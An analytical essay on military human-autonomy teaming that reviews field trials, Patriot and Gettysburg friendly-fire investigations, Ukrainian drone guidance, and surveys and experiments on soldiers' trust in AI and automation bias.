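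Fan-out suggests one reason to want that evidence. A fighter pilot who directs wingmen also has to fly, watch for threats and talk to others. If each wingman needs one-seventh of a person's attention, as in the example of the seven drones, and the pilot can spare only a quarter, the pilot can direct 0.25 × 7 = 1.75 wingmen, so even two would be slightly too many. More capable software would raise the figure, as would giving the job to someone who isn't flying.

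Australia has tried the second option with the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed aircraft that Boeing developed there. In a 2025 demonstration, an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a large crewed radar aircraft, directed two real Ghost Bats and a simulated one against an airborne target. In December 2025, a Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with a missile. A crewed fighter supplied the targeting data, and a Wedgetail's crew gave permission to fire. This test is stronger evidence than a launch at a digital target because the whole chain of people and machines had to work. But it was one arranged shot, and nobody published how often the chain failed in rehearsal or how a crewed fighter would have done in the Ghost Bat's place.

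Sweden's Saab and the German company Helsing tested a different division of work in 2025. Helsing's software flew a Gripen E fighter through simulated long-range combat and signaled to the pilot on board when to fire. In one flight, the opponent was another crewed Gripen. This arrangement is closer to a team than the X-62A dogfights because the pilot had to decide whether to follow the software's advice. It would suit the three-way comparison, since the same aircraft could fly the same engagement in all three conditions. In their announcements, the companies mainly reported that the flights took place, rather than scores for such a comparison.

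### What field trials add, and what they would need to measure

Terrain and weather caused problems that few simulators would have included. In OFFSET, the second team's operator had to draw no-go zones by hand because the digital map left out some trees. Vehicles lost contact when buildings blocked the line of sight to the network's base station. Cold weather affected the virtual-reality controllers, so the commanders warmed them inside their clothes. A designer who had seen only laboratory results might spend years improving the explanations on a display when keeping the display updated was the more urgent problem.

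Field trials can also reproduce lost links. *GURU* reports that another DARPA programme, CODE, had one mission commander supervise several cooperating aircraft, including in trials where communications and satellite navigation were unavailable. Hepworth and colleagues proposed letting machines act on a commander's intent for this situation. CODE demonstrated that aircraft can keep working together without a link, but finding out whether they act as the commander would have wanted also requires comparing their choices with the commander's.

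Exercises can also involve the people who would do the job, although OFFSET shows that they don't always. Few public accounts say how many people a trial needed or how often they intervened:

| Trial | People directing the machines | Takeovers | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| OFFSET, first team | One commander for up to 93 real vehicles, plus support staff | Orders logged, but no takeover rate | Workload measured; no comparison |
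| OFFSET, second team | One operator and one commander for 174, plus support staff | Not reported | Coverage and detections; no comparison |
| Robotic Combat Vehicle | Two per robot | Mostly remote driving | No public comparison |
| Fort Bragg breaching | Not reported | Not reported | Successful runs described |
| X-62A dogfights | Safety pilots aboard | None during dogfights | Result not released |
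| Ghost Bat, 2025 | One operator for two real aircraft and one simulated | Not reported | One target destroyed |

None of these trials had a published control group. The Fort Bragg engineers, for example, could have breached the same obstacles with crewed vehicles on alternate days and compared the time taken and the number of people exposed. A third set of runs with remote control alone would have shown how much of the benefit came from autonomy and how much from removing the crew from the vehicle.

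Repetition is harder because it costs so much. If crewed teams succeed in 80% of breaches and robotic teams in 90%, the Army would need about 200 attempts of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. No exercise will provide that many. But evaluators can get much more information from each run by recording continuous quantities, such as minutes under observation, seconds of operator attention per robot, and distance between takeovers. These measurements would also supply the two times in the fan-out formula.

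Takeover counts are also hard to interpret, because a low number can mean that the machine performed well or that the operator was too busy or too trusting to step in. Nobody plants the machine's errors in an exercise, so someone has to review the recordings afterwards and decide which interventions were necessary and where a necessary one was missing. Some of the cameras needed for such recordings were already airborne at Fort Bragg.

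Secrecy explains some of the gaps in the public record, since armed forces have good reason not to disclose how often their robots fail. It is a less convincing reason to omit how many operators a pickup truck needs. Outsiders can't tell whether armed forces have much better data than they release, or how many trials were kept from the press because they went badly.

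## Wartime use and accident investigations

Armed forces can keep a failed exercise secret more easily than a missile strike that kills an ally's aircrew. The best-documented cases involve Patriot, a US Army missile system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. Soldiers had the authority to stop the launch in both cases.

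In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it (roughly levels 5 and 6 on the ten-point scale). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and led the laboratory's study of the shootdowns. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

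Patriot is a borderline case under O'Neill's definition of a human-autonomy team. The crew and the system depended on each other, and the system had a distinct role, which was to classify what the radar detected. But the system applied fixed criteria, so it had little agency beyond its permission to fire. The cases are still relevant because the operator of a more capable machine may also have to decide within seconds whether to believe its classification.

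### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had the Tornado's data recorder, its wreckage and witness statements from both countries. The aircraft was returning to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an electronic identification signal. The descending Tornado met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

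The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The system sent an identification request and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed.

Accounts of the time available differ. FlightGlobal reports that the crew had less than a minute while monitoring up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had intercepted a ballistic missile the day before. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable because of the evidence the inquiry had, though Hawley may have been timing a shorter part of the process.

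Several safeguards failed before the crew had to decide:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Classification criteria | They covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were very broad |
| Encrypted identification signal | The battery's equipment worked, but the Tornado's had a fault that its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted identification signal | The battery did not have the codes loaded |
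| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Aircraft routes | The return procedures did not allow for where the Patriot batteries were |
| Crew training | It concentrated on generic threats rather than Iraqi ones or false alarms |

The unanswered identification request did very little to confirm the computer's classification, because the lack of a reply was already part of the basis for classifying the aircraft as a missile. Waiting would have given the crew new information, and the British inquiry thought that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the missile had been real, and the Army trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

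US Central Command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's identification equipment and found no negligence by the crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry listed that fault as one of eight contributory factors. The longer list is more useful for preventing another accident because, although working equipment would have saved this Tornado, the next aircraft with a fault would have faced the same broad criteria.

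### Why the alarm deserved more doubt

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, noted that Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is more than 4,000 coalition sorties for each missile engaged.

At that ratio, even a small error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose that 2% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an identification request, while missiles never answer. The 4,000 flights for each real missile would then include 80 silent aircraft. If 1% of those fit the missile criteria, there would be 0.8 false alarms for each real one, and about 44% of all alarms would be friendly aircraft. If tighter criteria reduced that 1% to 0.1%, the share would fall to about 7%.

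These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why the British inquiry wanted criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. The same software could be suitable in a war with heavy missile attacks, because a much larger share of alarms would be real. The Defense Science Board thought a largely automatic procedure would be needed against such attacks.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was lost, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley says commanders apparently wanted a second look before firing. The batteries could stay in automatic mode because a launcher on standby would not fire.

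Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's finding that one battery reported an incoming missile and the command centre above it also designated the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery detected what it took to be the same missile and concluded that it was itself the target, and each unit's report made the others more confident.

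Hawley, however, writes that electromagnetic interference produced a false track and that there was no missile. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed target, and found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the agreement between the batteries may have been very weak evidence of a missile. Two independent radars that each raise a false alarm 1% of the time would both do so only once in 10,000 occasions, but if the same interference always affected both, they would both do so once in 100.

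The two accounts also differ on the order to fire. The Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley writes that the tactical director, the officer in charge at the centre, ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. In Hawley's account, the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the director either did not know about the mode or forgot it under pressure. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an unofficial copy of a news story, quotes Central Command saying that the centre ordered the battery to "launch status" and violated procedures in doing so. That fits Hawley's account better, though the copy is a weak source.

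An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers that judgment hindsight bias. Central Command told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Why formal authority was not an effective check

Both cases fell short of the NATO working group's standard for meaningful human control, which requires more than the power to intervene. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held fire, but they had about a minute to decide and no access to the wider picture of the airspace. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case could also have prevented the launch, but did not foresee that bringing the launchers to "ready" would cause it.

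Hawley reports that operational tests had already revealed Patriot's misclassification problems, but that this information did not reach operator training or procedures. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors and never tested whether they could. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army tended to put inexperienced people in key positions.

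Supervising a machine also poses a more basic difficulty, discussed in *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005). The supervisor has to know what the machine should be doing, but if designers can specify that completely, a computer can do it faster and more reliably. People are most useful in ambiguous situations, and to correct the machine they need either better judgement or information it lacks. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had little information beyond what the computer had already used.

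Hawley's team blamed the shootdowns partly on automation bias, meaning unwarranted reliance on automation. This is plausible, but the team worked from documents, interviews and observations of training, which can't easily show whether a crew fired because it trusted the system or because it was doing as it was told. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed its rules of engagement. If a crew with doubts would still have fired because its rules and training favoured firing, changing the rules would have helped more than making crews sceptical. Hawley also had a stake in the explanation because he had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, though his warning does seem to have been right.

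### What changed afterwards

After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request permission. No more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign, so the restriction was never tested. Similar restrictions were still in place as of 2017.

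Later changes tried to give operators more control without such a high cost:

- **Weapon Safe.** Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), also by Hawley, describes a new setting that requires operators to consent to each engagement.
- **Communications and software.** The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that better identifies objects and matches tracks from different sensors.
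- **Command.** The Army tested a larger coordination centre at battalion level, which could take over firing decisions from the two people in a battery's control van.
- **Training.** Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to question the system's classifications.
- **British aircraft.** The RAF commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended checking every aircraft's identification equipment after take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of failure.

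Weapon Safe moves Patriot back to about level 5 on the scale, where the system needs the operator's consent to fire. But that requirement would probably not have saved the Tornado, because the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew decided to launch. More information and better training address that problem more directly.

Progress on training was slow. When the Army tested new Patriot software and the coordination centre in 2006, Hawley's team observed friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them "all-too-frequently", in circumstances like those of 2003. The test crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. Training was not much longer than before, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly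 proficient.

### The cruiser Gettysburg

A more recent accident had some of the same causes. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* summarises the Navy's investigation.

The ship's data link with other vessels and aircraft had been failing for weeks and was down for about three hours that evening. The strike group's identification equipment also had faults that nobody had properly fixed. People on Gettysburg still believed both systems were working and all friendly aircraft had landed. The two jets were labelled "unknown" rather than "friendly", and the crew mistook them for incoming missiles. The captain had lost situational awareness, and the team in the command centre could not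 help him regain it.

In both this case and the Tornado's, people took missing information as a sign of danger when the equipment that should have supplied it was faulty. Operators can't calibrate their trust in an identification system without knowing whether it is working. A display showing when each aircraft last answered correctly would help them distinguish a jet that answered ten minutes ago and then went silent from an object that never answered.

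After a pilot radioed "Stop shooting at us", the officer responsible for the watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire. Gettysburg had fired both missiles within about a minute, so an order that late could only have prevented further shots. Several people with authority were present, but they did not act as an effective check. In a summary quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, the Navy blamed too little joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the strike group.

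The Gettysburg accident does not count as a case of human-autonomy teaming, because the reported findings do not describe a machine with significant agency. They also do not separate the software's part in the misidentification from the crew's. The accident is evidence about how people act when a network they depend on fails, which would also be a problem for human-autonomy teams.

### Ukrainian drones and ground vehicles

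Some Ukrainian attack drones have automated terminal guidance. The operator flies the drone by video, chooses a target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target in the video and steers the drone for the last part of the flight, so the drone can still hit the target if jamming cuts the operator's link.

The operator chooses the target, and the software steers toward it and checks whether it is still tracking the same object. The software has so little discretion that it is closer to an autopilot than to a teammate. The operator can still have less control than the scale suggests, because once the link is lost, an operator who notices a civilian beside the target can't call off the attack.

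Most accounts of results come from military units, officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to publicise hits, and outsiders can rarely check these accounts against a full record of launches. Even an accurate hit rate could make guidance look worse than it is if operators save guided drones for heavily jammed areas, or better if they lock on only when the picture is clear. A fair test would randomly assign guided and unguided drones to similar missions, but a unit under attack has little reason to do this.

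Ukraine also uses uncrewed ground vehicles to carry supplies, evacuate wounded soldiers and sometimes fire weapons. People drive many of them remotely, so those vehicles, like bomb-disposal robots, fail the agency test. A vehicle that delivers ammunition under fire may well save a driver's life, but that benefit comes from removing the driver and provides little evidence about teaming.

### The intelligence tool in Operation Epic Fury

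In May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee about an AI tool in use since the first day of Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury, AFSOC chief says*). The tool converts Top Secret intelligence to the lower Secret level so that aircrews and drone operators can use it to avoid Iranian threats. Conley said the process used to take people 20 to 30 minutes, and that nine crew members using AI "bots" could do it in two to three seconds.

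The software converts and transfers the items, people supervise it, and aircrews presumably decide how to respond. At that speed nobody could read each item before it goes out, so supervisors probably check samples or stop the tool when something looks wrong. Possible errors include omitting a threat and releasing a secret that should have stayed at the higher level.

The tool pushes information to people who need it, which was among the things the software pilot in the drone-crew experiments did badly. It also fills a role that people used to fill. It has significant agency if it judges which threats matter to which aircraft, but not if it only reformats what it receives, and Conley's description could fit either.

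The claim that the tool saved many aircraft is much less certain than the claim that it saved time. Conley said the command had data to support the claim about aircraft, but Seck reports no figures and no outside check. A saved aircraft is also hard to define. If 100 crews changed course after a warning and 3% of them would otherwise have been hit, the warnings saved only three aircraft, and the old process might have warned some of those three in time. The most informative cases would be those in which an aircraft reached a threat less than 20 minutes after the intelligence became available, because the old process would have been too slow to warn the crew.

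Seck also reports that hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran, an F-15E and an A-10. To judge the tool, one would need to know whether it had warned those crews.

### What wartime cases can and cannot show

Wartime cases provide evidence that experiments can't. The Patriot crew, for example, believed a missile was about to hit them. Accidents also expose failures too rare to appear in a trial. There were two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties, and at that rate an exercise would need about 61,000 flights to have a 95% chance of producing at least one.

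How dangerous Patriot looks depends on what the two shootdowns are compared with. They amounted to 0.005% of coalition sorties and 18% of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units. The second figure matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a launch, but with only 11 engagements, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%. The Army emphasised that Patriot destroyed all nine ballistic missiles it engaged, though the Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success.

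Inquiries are also better at explaining what a machine did than what people would have done differently. The British inquiry could say firmly that an encrypted reply would have kept the system from classifying the Tornado as a missile, because that follows from how the software worked. The inquiry also judged that a better picture of the airspace would have helped the crew, which is reasonable but can't be tested.

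The most important missing number is how often operators correctly overruled the system. If Patriot misclassified 50 friendly aircraft in 2003 and crews held fire on 48 of them, they caught 96% of its mistakes, but if it misclassified only the two that were shot down, they caught none. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but correct decisions to hold fire, unlike shootdowns, usually don't prompt an inquiry.

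## Interviews and surveys of military personnel

Soldiers can describe decisions that no accident inquiry would examine, such as ignoring a machine or switching it off. Two US Army majors described such decisions to Huang, Cooke and colleagues (2020) for *Interaction Metrics and Models for Next Generation Combat Vehicle Concepts*, which examined how crews might work with robotic fighting vehicles. One major recalled that when part of a computer system's information turned out to be wrong or confusing, people usually turned off or ignored the whole source.

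### Who must tell whom what

Huang and colleagues had no experienced robotic crews to observe, so they relied on Army manuals, a team member's experience of leading a tank platoon, and interviews with two majors, which lasted one and two hours. One major had led an Abrams tank platoon and a Bradley scout platoon. The other had ten years' experience as an infantry officer, during which he or she had led a mechanised platoon and taught at an infantry school.

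The analysis covers a movement to contact, in which a platoon advances to find an enemy whose position it knows only vaguely. After contact, the platoon leader can attack, defend, bypass the enemy, delay or withdraw. The imagined platoon has two sections, each with seven soldiers who ride in one crewed vehicle and control two robotic ones. Two soldiers operate each of the three vehicles, and the seventh may command the section.

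Huang and colleagues broke this operation into 23 tasks and 169 subtasks. They identified 28 essential interactions between two or more people or machines. An interaction was essential if its failure would probably lead to missed targets, damage or a failed mission. Examples include reporting where a target is, discussing whether to engage it, and ordering a cease-fire.

The platoon's 14 soldiers could form 91 pairs. If its four robots could also message everyone, there would be 153 pairs. As a rule of thumb, one major said, a commander should directly manage no more than four people, so a platoon leader normally speaks to one person in each vehicle while the others listen. A robot that sent every report straight to the platoon leader would undermine this arrangement.

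Both majors generally avoided their vehicle's digital map during operations and used the radio, a GPS device and a paper map instead. The icons were hard to read and slow to update, and the touchscreen was difficult to use in a moving vehicle. They wanted to look up information when they needed it, and found maintenance alarms distracting at busy moments. But they expected subordinates to report some things immediately, such as the distance and direction of an enemy tank, or any problem that stopped them from doing their task.

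In one example from the study, a robotic vehicle is driving itself when it detects an obstacle. It alerts its operator and the vehicle commander. The commander identifies the object as a roadside bomb and tells the operator to avoid it. The operator acknowledges the order, takes manual control and steers around the bomb.

The robot's message would have to include more than the word "obstacle", because the commander needs to know where the object is, what the robot detected and whether the robot has stopped. A robot travelling at 5 metres per second would cover 50 metres during a ten-second exchange before the operator took over. The robot would also need to describe the location in terms everyone shares, because the operator sits in another vehicle, where "left" could mean a different direction. When the operator takes control, the robot has to detect this, stop steering and confirm the handover.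 Otherwise the commander might see it swerve without knowing whether a person or the software was responsible.

Huang and colleagues turned such needs into more than 20 proposed communication rules, including clear handovers and a visible distinction between human and machine inputs. They had not yet tested whether the rules improved performance. The interviews provide more information about the needs of platoon leaders than about those of drivers and gunners, and both majors drew on experience with crewed vehicles.

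Two interviews are also too few to find all the common problems. If 30% of platoon leaders had met a particular difficulty, there would be a 49% chance that neither of two randomly chosen leaders had met it. With 17 leaders, the chance that none had met it would be about 0.2%.

### What soldiers and officers wanted

Maathuis and Cools cite 2022 research by Sawant, Mallick, McNeese and Chalil Madathil on soldiers' views of AI teammates in route clearance, which involves finding and removing threats such as roadside bombs. They conclude from it that two-way communication and mutual understanding are important.

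In interviews about the related task of route reconnaissance, 18 active-duty soldiers said they would trust an AI teammate more if it communicated clearly, explained its decisions and provided timely updates. They wanted it to supply critical information to help them make decisions under time pressure, which implies that they expected to make those decisions themselves.

The researchers who conducted those interviews then built a virtual-reality reconnaissance mission. When the AI explained its recommendations, participants detected more threats, missed fewer dangers and reported less workload. Adding audio to the visual updates helped them stay aware of their surroundings and finish faster. The experiment is better evidence for explanations than the interviews alone because it shows a benefit to performance as well as a preference. It also fits the laboratory finding that giving reasons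 usually helps more than giving only a confidence figure.

In *From Tools to Teammates*, Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021) studied attitudes at a higher level of command. They interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers, from major to major general, and one senior civilian expert about automation in command and control up to 2030. The officers came from units, brigades, divisions and higher headquarters, so the researchers could compare people with different kinds of experience.

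Several officers worried about the growing range, precision and speed of modern weapons. That would be a reason to want faster machines, but Neads and colleagues argue that what the Army gains from autonomy will also depend on what soldiers trust machines to do. They give the example of the French Army in 1940. Many of its tanks were technically better than Germany's, but its officers doubted that short-service conscripts could conduct offensive operations, so they dismissed armoured manoeuvre. An army that distrusts its robots could likewise give them only minor jobs, even if they are capable of more.

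These officers are well placed to explain how the Army might write doctrine for autonomous systems. They are less representative of the people who would operate a robot every day, because nobody below the rank of major took part. Seventeen interviews can show a range of opinions but are a poor basis for estimating how common each opinion is.

In surveys of Finnish general staff students in 2023 and 2025, the officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks with a "human on the loop". This usually means that a person supervises the machine and can stop it, but does not necessarily approve each action. Patriot's automatic mode would meet that description, so these officers may have accepted more autonomy than the phrase suggests to a layperson.

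### What experts want from testbeds

McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues surveyed 12 military experts and 11 researchers to plan the testbed behind *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*. The experts were generally sceptical of artificial agents. They said that trust would grow with familiarity, a good track record and an understanding of how an agent works. It would fall if the agent acted erratically or surprisingly, showed bias, was misled by false information or acted without human involvement.

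The two groups disagreed about realism. Researchers wanted specific military tasks, while the military experts were more willing to accept substitutes such as incident response or paintball. The experts cared more about whether the task included time pressure, uncertainty, surprises and hostile acts. A testbed can therefore look military without creating the conditions soldiers consider important. Most of the laboratory experiments had time pressure, but few had an opponent trying to make the machine fail.

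The researchers wanted to vary the agents' characteristics and measure workload, attention and communication. The military experts also valued measures of communication, but said existing assessments mostly measure outcomes and rely on expert judgement. Both groups wanted speed and accuracy recorded. All 12 military experts were partners of Sonalysts, the company that conducted the survey, so their answers are more useful as design advice than as a measure of military opinion.

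### Surveys of officers and cadets

Paul Lushenko, an Army lieutenant colonel who teaches at the US Army War College, conducted one of the few survey experiments on officers' trust in AI. In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges read about a hypothetical war against a powerful adversary. As he explains in the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, each officer considered nine versions of a new AI-enhanced military technology. After each one, they rated their trust in partnering with it from 1 ("strongly distrust") to 5 ("strongly trust").

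This is a conjoint experiment, in which researchers randomly vary several features at once and compare the average ratings for different versions of each feature. For example, if strike systems averaged 2.5 and intelligence systems averaged 3.2, the difference would estimate the effect of using the technology to kill, averaged over the other features.

| Feature | What raised officers' trust |
|---|---|
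| Use | Non-lethal tasks, such as gathering intelligence |
| Human control | Supervision by a person rather than full autonomy |
| Precision | Fewer misidentified targets |
| Expected results | Fewer civilian casualties, better protection for friendly forces and a larger contribution to the mission |
| Oversight | Use consistent with international law |

Officers' trust fell especially sharply when a machine was both lethal and fully autonomous. A lack of oversight also reduced trust, even when they read that China or Russia was adopting similar technology. One officer wanted more than 95% accuracy from a strike system if no human would be accountable for it.

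Because Lushenko assigned these features at random, the experiment gives good evidence that they affected the ratings. It gives weaker evidence about the overall level of trust. The officers gave more than 800 ratings, but an officer who is generally suspicious of AI will tend to give several low ones. If two ratings by the same officer had a correlation of 0.3, then 800 ratings would provide about as much information about average trust as 235 independent ratings (800/(1 + 8 × 0.3)). Lushenko also notes that the officers were a convenience sample and do not represent the US military.

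In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the technology more than the war-college officers did. They were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, especially if the systems contributed more to the mission. He suggests the difference is generational, but the two groups also differed in rank and experience. If experience is the cause, the cadets may become more cautious as their careers progress.

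Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used the same method to study AI that supports strategic decisions. He surveyed officers at the same two colleges in the same month, so these results may not be independent of the earlier ones. Strategic decisions also differ from the choices a tank commander or drone operator makes.

Two reports from May 2026 compare cadets with civilians. Samotin (2026) describes a survey experiment on automation bias with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and a demographically similar sample of the public. Defense One (2026), apparently covering the same comparison, reports that 87.7% of cadets saw strong beneficial applications for AI, against 72.5% of the public, and that 79.5% of cadets found AI "exciting", against 61.6% of the public. But about twice as many cadets as civilians worried about dangerous consequences.

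Cadets could reasonably be both more enthusiastic and more worried, for instance if they knew more about how armed forces might use AI. A single trust score would partly hide this, because someone with strong hopes and strong fears might choose the same middle answer as someone with no opinion.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the findings suggest training could reduce automation bias in military personnel. That is plausible, but a comparison of cadets and civilians can't separate the effect of training from differences in who chooses a military career. A better test would randomly assign some cadets to extra training, then give all the cadets AI advice, some of it wrong.

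Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of a study that found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, or rejecting a machine's advice too readily. The aversion was strongest in scenarios with high collateral damage, and explanations reduced it. This agrees with Lushenko's finding of lower trust in lethal systems.

### How hypothetical questions shape the answers

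Lushenko defines trust as the belief that a new capability will perform as expected, but many of the answers seem to reflect whether officers approved of using it. A weapon can perform as expected and still be illegal. One officer described distrusting a system that might kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians to save at most two soldiers. This is a moral objection, and it would apply even if the system worked perfectly.

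All the scenarios also involved AI, and officers might have rated a crewed aircraft just as low if it had caused the same casualties. Measuring distrust of AI in particular would require scenarios in which people did the same job with the same results. An older survey did compare crewed and uncrewed aircraft. According to Lushenko, Schneider and Macdonald reported in 2017 that personnel who direct air strikes and artillery preferred crewed aircraft when troops on the ground were under fire. Drone operators disputed the finding.

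Average ratings also depend on the mix of scenarios. If half the systems in a survey cause mass civilian casualties, respondents will appear more sceptical than if nearly all the systems carry supplies. Respondents who see nine versions in a row may pay more attention to whatever changes between them, such as the number of civilian deaths, and react to it more strongly than they would to a single report in the field.

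An officer who asks for "95% accuracy" might mean that a system should classify 95% of vehicles correctly, or that 95% of the vehicles it flags as enemy should be enemy vehicles. The difference would matter a great deal in a strike. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 belong to the enemy, and classifies 95% of each group correctly. It flags 19 enemy vehicles and 49 others, so only 28% of the vehicles it flags are valid targets. To meet the second standard while still flagging 19 enemy vehicles, it could wrongly flag only one of the other 980.

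The term "human supervision" is similarly vague. A respondent may imagine an attentive operator with time to investigate, but the soldiers supervising Patriot had about a minute to decide whether to engage the Tornado. Surveys would give designers more useful answers if they specified the time available, the information on the screen and the operator's other duties.

### Why stated trust may not predict reliance

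*Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) links people's trust in AI to their perception of qualities such as human control, security and honesty. Those perceptions can be wrong, and even accurate ones may not determine what an operator does. Laboratory evidence on workload suggests that busy operators may follow advice they distrust. A soldier who trusts a drone may also reject one of its recommendations because the camera view is poor.

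The two majors' accounts come a little closer to measuring reliance because they described past behaviour. Their habit of switching off unreliable sources contrasts with experiments in which participants accepted wrong advice. Both can be true, since the majors could fall back on the radio and a paper map, but many laboratory participants had no other good source. The majors may also have been recalling the failures they noticed, whereas an experimenter can count unnoticed failures too.

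Attitudes to machine autonomy are harder to reconcile with behaviour. War-college officers distrusted fully autonomous weapons, and McCarthy's experts disliked agents acting without human involvement. But in Rebensky and colleagues' target identification experiment, trust ratings did not differ reliably between levels of autonomy, and participants left the most errors uncorrected when the drones confirmed their own labels. The task involved labelling soldiers rather than killing them, which may explain why participants did not report less trust at higher levels of autonomy. Still, people who object strongly to full autonomy could supervise a highly autonomous system badly.

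The cadets in the experiment by Tossell and colleagues also showed little sign of algorithm aversion, since they changed their answers about as often with a robot adviser as with a human one. The experiment was small, but it suggests that people's general opinions about AI in war may be a poor predictor of how they will respond to a familiar adviser with a reasonable argument.

One major said that less communication often indicates a well-functioning team, whereas in the experiments the expert drone crews sent more status updates than the others. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the major was talking about crews who had worked together for a long time and could infer a lot from a short message, while the students in the drone crews had just met. A machine that joins an experienced crew might therefore need to communicate more at first and less later.

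Some soldiers avoid automation even after extensive training. In one gunnery study of human-autonomy crews, soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the new technology. The researchers thought this might be because the equipment was new to the soldiers and still early in its development. Anyone surveying soldiers at that point might mistake sensible caution about a prototype for a lasting dislike of autonomy.

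### Opinions about doctrine and training

In *Will airmen trust AI?*, Tucker (2026) wrote in September that the US Air Force would need new doctrine, training and permissions to make leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents. This is a judgement, not a survey finding. Permissions are important because an airman who trusts an agent still can't rely on it for a task that commanders have not authorised.

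Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall said in July that simulations and exercises would be key to building trust in uncrewed wingmen (Stassis, 2026, *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*). This fits the military experts' emphasis on familiarity and a track record. However, the simulations would have to include realistic failures to calibrate trust better. Pilots who practised only with a wingman that always worked would probably trust it more without learning when to doubt it.

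In the transcript of AFA's panel discussion *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey set a goal of "high trust human machine teams". Calibrated trust would be a better target for training. Instructors could score how airmen respond to an agent's good and bad recommendations, as well as asking whether they trust it.
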